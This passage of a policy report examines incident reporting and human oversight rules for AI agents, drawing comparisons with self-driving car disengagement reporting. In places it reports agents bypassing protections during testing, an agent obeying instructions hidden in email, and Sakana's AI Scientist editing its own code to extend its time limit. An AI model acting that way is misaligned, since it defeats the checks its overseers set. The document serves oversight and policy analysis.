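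The reporting duty also falls on frontier developers, although other companies make most of the decisions about oversight. A shop or software vendor that builds on a frontier developer's model decides who approves refunds and what the agent's credentials allow, but the duty does not cover it. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to cover permissions, reviewers or recovery. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

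New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. From January 2027, large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. This deadline is shorter than California's, but the reporting duty still does not cover incidents such as deleted databases or wrong refunds.

### Subpoenas and the White House Accord

The FTC can also demand records that no law requires companies to publish. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Those documents could show what agents were permitted to do and where approval gates failed, but the FTC generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case. Companies must give the FTC only what it asks for, and a subpoena does not require them to report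 later incidents.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines.

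Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These four goals do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

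A deadline for hiring an auditor also doesn't specify which software and records the auditor will use, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades depend on both. The Accord's audits cover models, not the permissions and approval gates that a deployer such as the shop sets up.

The Accord could still have some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor monitors its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, even though the company had been free not to hire one.

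### The United Kingdom's regulators

The UK has no AI Act. Four regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. It came with no new statute, so companies have the same duties as before.

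Three weeks earlier, the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, had said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). A deployer therefore cannot answer a complaint by saying that the agent chose the action. The ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about agents that reportedly bypassed protections during testing. It had found nobody in breach and was collecting evidence for guidance and a statutory code.

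The CMA's guidance for traders is closer to the shop's situation. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA expects regular, human-led reviews of how agents perform, including how they handle refunds and complaints. Traders must also promptly correct an agent that breaks consumer law. A shop that never reviews its agent's refunds would not meet the CMA's expectations. But the shop doesn't have to send its reviews to the CMA or show them to customers.

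Authorised financial firms have a broader duty to report. They must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told, under a general principle that predates AI agents and applies however the law classifies the software. A bank whose agent paid thousands of customers the wrong amount would almost certainly have to report it. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that bring agents into financial services.

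For other companies, regulators depend partly on cooperation. In November the four regulators wrote to ministers, and *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". If the law required companies to hand over this information before launching an agent, regulators would have less need to ask for it.

### An office agent deletes a client's records

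Suppose an accounting firm with 40 employees uses an office agent to remove duplicate files. The agent's vendor built it on another company's model. One night the agent wrongly deletes 3,000 files belonging to a client, including payroll records for the client's 60 employees. The firm discovers this at 9:00 on Tuesday.

| Law or commitment | Duty to report the deletion? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Tidying files is not a high-risk use, so this stays true after December 2027 |
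| EU or UK GDPR | Possibly | The loss of personal data is a breach, even if it was accidental |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No deaths, injuries, catastrophe or deception of the model's developer |
| US state laws on data breaches | Usually not | Most concern outsiders who obtain data, not data that someone deletes |
| SEC rules on cybersecurity incidents | Only if the firm is listed and the loss is material | The firm would have four business days after deciding that it was material |
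| FTC Act | No | It covers what the vendor claimed, and requires no incident report |
| White House Accord | No | Neither the firm nor the vendor signed it |

The strongest duty comes from a privacy law that has no special rule for agents. If the firm runs the payroll on the client's instructions, it must tell the client about the breach without undue delay. The client must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the firm itself decides how the data is used, its own 72-hour deadline is 9:00 on Friday.

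Rollback can determine whether a breach must be reported to the authority. If the firm restores every file by noon, the employees probably face no risk, and whoever is responsible for the data only has to record the breach internally. If the records are gone and people may be paid late, whoever is responsible should tell the authority, and also the employees if the risk to them is high. If the 3,000 files were engineering drawings with no personal data in them, the GDPR would require nothing, even if the client lost a year's work.

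A notification must cover the nature of the breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, the likely consequences and the measures taken, which would normally include any restoration of the data. "Accidental deletion by office software" could satisfy the first item without revealing that an agent acted, that its credential could delete whole folders or that nobody had to approve the deletion. The authority can ask about these details, but only if it knows to. The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

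If the vendor had promised in its advertising that its agent never deletes a file without approval, the firm could complain to a consumer protection authority or sue. The vendor would still have no general duty to warn other customers that the same thing might happen to them.

The client can get more from a contract than from any of these laws. The contract could require the accounting firm to report any unauthorised deletion within 24 hours, whether or not personal data is involved, and to provide the log, the scope of the agent's credential, the name of anyone who approved the action and the result of the restore. The firm would need matching terms with its vendor, because some of those records may exist only on the vendor's servers.

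## Proposals for standard reports on agents, and the precedent of self-driving vehicles

The accounting firm's client could learn most of what it needs through a contract, but it would have to know what to ask, and other customers would never see the answers. Researchers and governments have therefore proposed standard records that would give the same kinds of facts about every agent. So far these proposals are voluntary. Companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report human takeovers for about a decade, so their experience can show what happens when such reports are compulsory.

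### Identifiers, agent cards and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed proposal that describes three kinds of measure: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient an AI agent is involved. It could be a single extra line in a request to a website. If a customer's shopping agent orders shoes from an online shop, the label might show only that an agent placed the order, or it might identify which one, which would let the shop trace a false order. The designers also have to decide which outputs need a label and who can see it, since the customer's bank may find it as useful as the shop does.

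Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It could also list the tools, permissions and goals of this particular copy of the agent, and the people and companies responsible for it. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could look up the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

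Because the card covers one copy of an agent, it could give a buyer facts that a product page leaves out. But the card is still a declaration, and like Dutta and Moharir's machine-readable record, it would become inaccurate if someone widened the agent's access and forgot to update the card.

In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can pause a suspicious one until the user confirms it, much as banks do with card payments. It doesn't require anyone to keep a record, which is good for privacy but leaves investigators nothing to examine. Activity logs provide a record, and Chan and colleagues want both the deployer and the providers of the agent's tools to hold them, which would give an auditor two accounts to compare.

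Very little of this would be public. When an agent runs someone's errands, its log reveals much of that person's life, so Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the detail and the number of records that each reader gets. A regulator might routinely receive totals, but see a named user's records only after showing a compelling need. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that people who run downloadable models themselves can bypass deployers. Companies that rent out computing power might notice a very large operation of this kind, but they wouldn't notice a single agent on a home computer.

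Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption. Later that year, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that agents, unlike human workers, can produce detailed records of their activities automatically. That weakens the objection that reporting would cost too much, at least for facts that software can count.

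A government could make agent cards compulsory and collect them in a public register, as the EU plans to do for high-risk systems. It would first have to decide what counts as one agent. A register of products would be short, but it could show only which settings customers can choose. A register of deployments would show the settings in use, but it would be long and hard to keep current, because a company can start and stop a thousand copies of an agent within hours. As a compromise, the government could require registration only for deployments that can spend more than a set amount or change more than a set number of people's records.

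### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which an agent can operate. A third party, such as a government body, a company or a nonprofit like METR, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run private tests. If the agent passed, its certificate would be kept with its other technical information, where developers and other agents could read it.

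The certificate would apply only to a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who added a tool that can change a database would have to renew the certificate, though Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor updates. Renewal would keep the certificate up to date, but it could be a heavy burden because developers of popular agents change them often.

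Certifying an agent by its highest level of autonomy creates a further difficulty. Claude Code ranges from L1 to L4 depending on its settings, so a certificate for the product as sold would have to list L4. A company that requires approval for every command would then hold the same certificate as one that has turned approval off. Distinguishing them would require a separate certificate for each deployer, or the developer would have to lock the setting. The certificate also would not reflect the stakes of the agent's tasks.

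Keeping the tests private makes it harder for a developer to train an agent to pass them, but it also requires the public to trust the issuer, whose independence would need the same scrutiny as an auditor's. A for-profit issuer that earns a fee for each certificate has a financial incentive to refuse few applicants.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards

In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework for companies that deploy agents. Its digital ministry called it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: limiting risks in advance, making humans "meaningfully accountable", adding technical controls and enabling users to act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but companies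 remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and released a starter kit for testing agents in October. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. A standard report would need these facts, among others. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI. Accreditation could help a buyer judge a test by an unknown firm, but a competent tester may still depend on the company that pays it.

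On 4 November, Singaporean MP Tin Pei Ling brought a motion on national infrastructure for digital identity. The government replied that it was working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles most of the work on standards. It writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February, supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on how agents can prove their identity. NIST also plans security evaluations that would help consumers compare products.

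The part most relevant to checking claims about oversight is a project on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to tie each action to a human authorization. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses.

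In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* used some of those responses to explain what goes wrong when people give agents their passwords. The agent can then impersonate its user, so an employee's name in a log doesn't show whether the employee or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it. It also warns against relying too heavily on approval requests. Attackers already exploit people's habit of tapping "approve" on repeated login prompts, and NIST expects people to form the same habit with agents that ask for approval often.

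If companies adopted such standards, an auditor could more easily tell which agent used which permission and who had authorized it. But the first phase covers only agents inside organisations, not those that come from outside, such as a customer's shopping agent. The planned result is a practice guide, which would not require companies to publish anything.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, does ask for publication. It lists ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices concern cases in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. That category is hard to reconcile with FTC chairman Andrew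 Ferguson's suggestion that "rogue" agents were mostly doing as they were told. Because it excludes actions an attacker instructed, a company could also follow the practices without reporting an agent that obeyed instructions hidden in an email, even if the damage was the same.

### A one-page report for the refund agent

None of these proposals includes a finished reporting form for a deployed agent. The table below is one possible version, with invented figures for the online shop's refund agent in November 2026. "With access" means an outsider could verify the entry with help from the shop and companies that hold their own records.

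| Field | Entry | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Agent 4.2, model last changed on 9 November | Only with attested hardware |
| Permissions | Read all orders, refund up to €100 to the card that paid | With access, by asking the payment provider what the key allows |
| Approval gate | The payment system holds refunds above €50 until a clerk approves them | With access, by trying a €51 refund in a test account |
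| Intervention rate: denominator | All 20,000 refund requests received, including failed and abandoned ones | Partly, because the payment provider sees only the refunds paid |
| Intervention rate: numerator | 3,400 requests in which a person acted before the outcome, or 17% | Partly, from approval records, time sheets and contracts |
| Who counts as a person | Anyone, including the vendor's staff and contractors abroad | Anyone can read the definition, but checking it requires payroll records |
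| Errors caught in review | Clerks refused 38 of 50 bad refunds planted as a test | With access, by planting new ones |
| Stop time | 12 seconds from pressing the button to the last tool call, tested on 3 November | With access, by watching a repeat |
| Last restore drill | 18 November: 200 orders restored in 50 minutes, no later changes lost, 30 emails not recoverable | With access, by watching a repeat |

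Of the 3,400 requests, clerks approved or refused 2,600, the agent handed 500 over to shop staff, and the vendor's contractors rewrote a reply in 300. If the vendor counted only the handovers, it could advertise that the agent handles 97.5% of requests by itself. Counting everything the shop's own staff did lowers the figure to 84.5%, and adding the contractors lowers it to 83%. A standard report should include all three counts as well as the percentage, so that readers can calculate the rate that matters to them.

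A reader with only this page can verify almost nothing on it, but it would still be useful because each entry is specific enough for an auditor to test and for a court to judge false. The contractors are the easiest item to hide, since their work may leave no trace in the payment system. The stop time and the drill are the easiest to verify, because an auditor can ask to see them again.

### Why disengagements per mile misled

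California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off because the technology has failed, or because safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. Companies report the number of disengagements, their causes and the miles driven, and the DMV publishes the results. Journalists used these results to rank companies by miles per disengagement, a measure that resembles the inverse of an agent's intervention rate.

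The ranking depended heavily on what each company decided to count. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,240 miles. Google explained that its drivers also switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year for reasons it considered routine, which it did not have to report. Apple's figure for 2018 was about one disengagement per mile. In July of that year it began singling out disengagements it considered "important", and by that count it had about one every 2,000 miles. Both ways of counting may be defensible, but the resulting rates can't be sensibly compared.

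The ranking could also be due to chance. For 2019, Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,219. Baidu ranked higher, but with only six disengagements, its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so the data didn't show which system was better.

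Even if every takeover were counted correctly, a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 20,000 miles on motorways and every 1,000 miles in cities. If it does 90% of its driving on motorways, it averages about 6,900 miles per takeover. If it splits its driving equally between the two, the same car averages about 1,900. A company that seeks out difficult junctions to learn from them would appear to have the worst technology. Public reporting also creates a safety risk, because a test driver who knows that every takeover will be published has a reason to wait a moment longer before intervening.

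The reports cover less as cars become more autonomous. They apply only to testing, so they omit miles a company drives with paying passengers under a deployment permit. They also omit driver assistance, which is how Tesla classified the systems in its customers' cars, so for years Tesla reported few or no autonomous miles in California. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on events such as system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles. A car blocking a junction is a better thing to count than a disengagement, because other people can see it.

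### Crash reports

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), instead ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes. The order covers crashes in which a self-driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA publishes the data, but companies can ask it to withhold details as confidential, as Tesla has often done with its descriptions of crashes.

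A crash is much harder to redefine than a disengagement, but crash totals can still mislead. In the first release, which covered about ten months, 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance were in Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned against comparing companies on these numbers, and the order does not require companies to report miles driven. An agent developer that keeps good logs would similarly look worse than one that keeps none.

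Compulsory reports can also be false. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. The company later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and paid $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The authorities could find the omission because there was a victim, witnesses and a video. If the refund agent had paid the wrong customer, the only evidence might have been a log held by the shop.

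### Remote staff behind driverless cars

Driverless cars can send requests for help to people in an office, and a request doesn't count as a disengagement if the car stays in autonomous mode. In 2023 Cruise acknowledged that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time.

In February 2026, a Waymo executive told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff work in the Philippines. Waymo then said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, around half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It said the assistants advise the cars but do not drive them.

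That is about one person for every 43 cars, which rules out a system like Presto's original one, where a worker entered every order. The ratio gives only an upper limit on how often the cars get help. If each request took half a minute, 70 people could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per car, and the true rate could be a small fraction of that. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote assistance, and his office reported that none would give a figure. More than ten years after California introduced disengagement reports, the companies were still withholding the figure most comparable to an agent's intervention rate.

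A report on agents could avoid this by counting all help, regardless of where the helper is or whether the software remains "in control". It could list advice separately from direct control, to distinguish a contractor who answers one question from one who does the whole job.

### The ruling on "Autopilot"

In 2022 California's DMV also accused Tesla of misleading buyers by calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", because the cars needed a driver's constant attention. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay attentive. An administrative judge nevertheless found the marketing deceptive, and the DMV adopted the decision in December 2025.

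The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would keep its licence. Tesla sued that month to overturn the finding.

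The case suggests that small print does not make up for a false name, which should worry a vendor that sells a "fully autonomous" agent and mentions approval steps in its documentation. It also shows that enforcement depends heavily on a regulator's powers. The DMV could threaten to stop sales in Tesla's largest US market, and the case still took more than three years. The FTC, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff would have to challenge a misleading name for an office agent, and none of them issues the vendor a licence they could withdraw.

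### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

Office agents lack most of what made reporting on vehicles possible:

| What reporting relies on | Vehicles | Office agents | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measure of use | Miles | No common unit | Finished tasks of one kind, such as refund requests |
| A licence | Permits that a state can suspend | None | A contract, or a payment provider's power to cancel a key |
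| Visible failures | Crashes and blocked roads | Wrong payments or deletions that nobody may notice | Planted errors and customers' complaints |
| Other witnesses | Police, insurers, hospitals and passers-by | Often none | Records held by banks and email providers |

A mile is an imperfect unit, because motorway driving differs from city driving, but every company measures it the same way. An agent's "task" could be one tool call or a week of work. Comparisons therefore make sense only between agents that do the same job, and a single intervention rate for all agents would be less informative than the ranking of self-driving companies by disengagements.

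The record of self-driving vehicles is still a useful guide to what a reporting form for agents should ask for. If companies report raw counts and definitions rather than only a ratio, readers can calculate a different ratio later if opinion changes about which one is right. Events that another party can see, such as a payment to the wrong account or a failed attempt to stop the agent, are better to ask about than events that only the company can classify. Cruise's case also suggests that a duty to report has limited value without a penalty for omissions.

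### Whether reports and controls should be compulsory

Anthropic argues that it is "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". Its main example is a rule that people must approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. In its Claude Code records, experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It would prefer that policymakers ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively.

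The high approval rate in Claude Code and NIST's warning about approval habits both support Anthropic's view, and NIST sells no agents. But the evidence for watching agents instead of approving each action comes mostly from programming, where mistakes are easier to catch. Once an agent has paid a wrong refund, the money is gone, so a clerk who watches and interrupts may be too late. In the experiment on overreach, people who reviewed each action also stopped far more overreach than people who relied on rules they had written beforehand. This supports requiring approval for a few high-stakes actions, but not for every action.

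Nearly any deployer could also claim to be "in a position to intervene". Passi and Singh (2026) make this standard more concrete in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they argue that a person can oversee an agent only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it does, have real control over it and have time to act. A pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell when to press it. A regulator could ask for evidence of each condition without dictating how the product should work. This evidence could include training records, the screen a reviewer sees, how long the agent takes to stop and how many cases a reviewer handles per hour.

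Staufer and colleagues, who compiled the AI Agent Index, suggest that structured requirements may be needed because voluntary disclosure has left so much out. The best argument against such requirements is California's experience with self-driving vehicles. The state chose a measure early, companies counted it differently, and the public drew conclusions that the numbers could not support. Putting "human in the loop" on a reporting form for agents in 2026 could repeat that mistake, and companies might add meaningless approval clicks to improve their score.

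That reply is stronger against a compulsory score than against compulsory disclosure. Researchers could see the flaws in the disengagement figures because the DMV had made companies publish them, along with their explanations. Companies had no such duty to the public for remote assistance, so outsiders could not argue about the definition. Disclosure rules could start with the largest deployments and expire after a few years unless lawmakers renewed them, which would limit the damage from a badly chosen reporting field. Passi and Singh also propose that deployers secure audit rights, access to incident records and independent review, so that the information isn't limited to what a company writes on a form.

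Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further than either side. They reviewed agent products and earlier research, and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. A model error that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then make further errors that build on the first. They would accept semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. Transparency alone would not satisfy them, because accurately reporting that an agent can override its limits does not stop it from doing so.

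Mitchell and colleagues define "fully autonomous" differently from L5, as describing a system that can write and run its own code beyond the constraints set for it. A refund agent with two fixed tools and no supervision would be at L5 but would not meet this definition. A programming agent could meet it if its code could escape its limits, even if a user had approved the first command. Passi and Singh describe a case close to what Mitchell and colleagues fear. When experiments by Sakana AI's AI Scientist ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

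The best reply is that this calls for a limit the agent cannot edit, such as a sandbox or narrow credentials, and not necessarily for a person at every step. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where a person's involvement would make the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a review of values and risks, which gives reasons to expect more harm from more autonomy but does not measure how much. Their position is most persuasive for agents that can reach live systems and rewrite their own restrictions. To enforce a ban on such agents, regulators would need to know which ones can do this, and at present they have no general right to that information.
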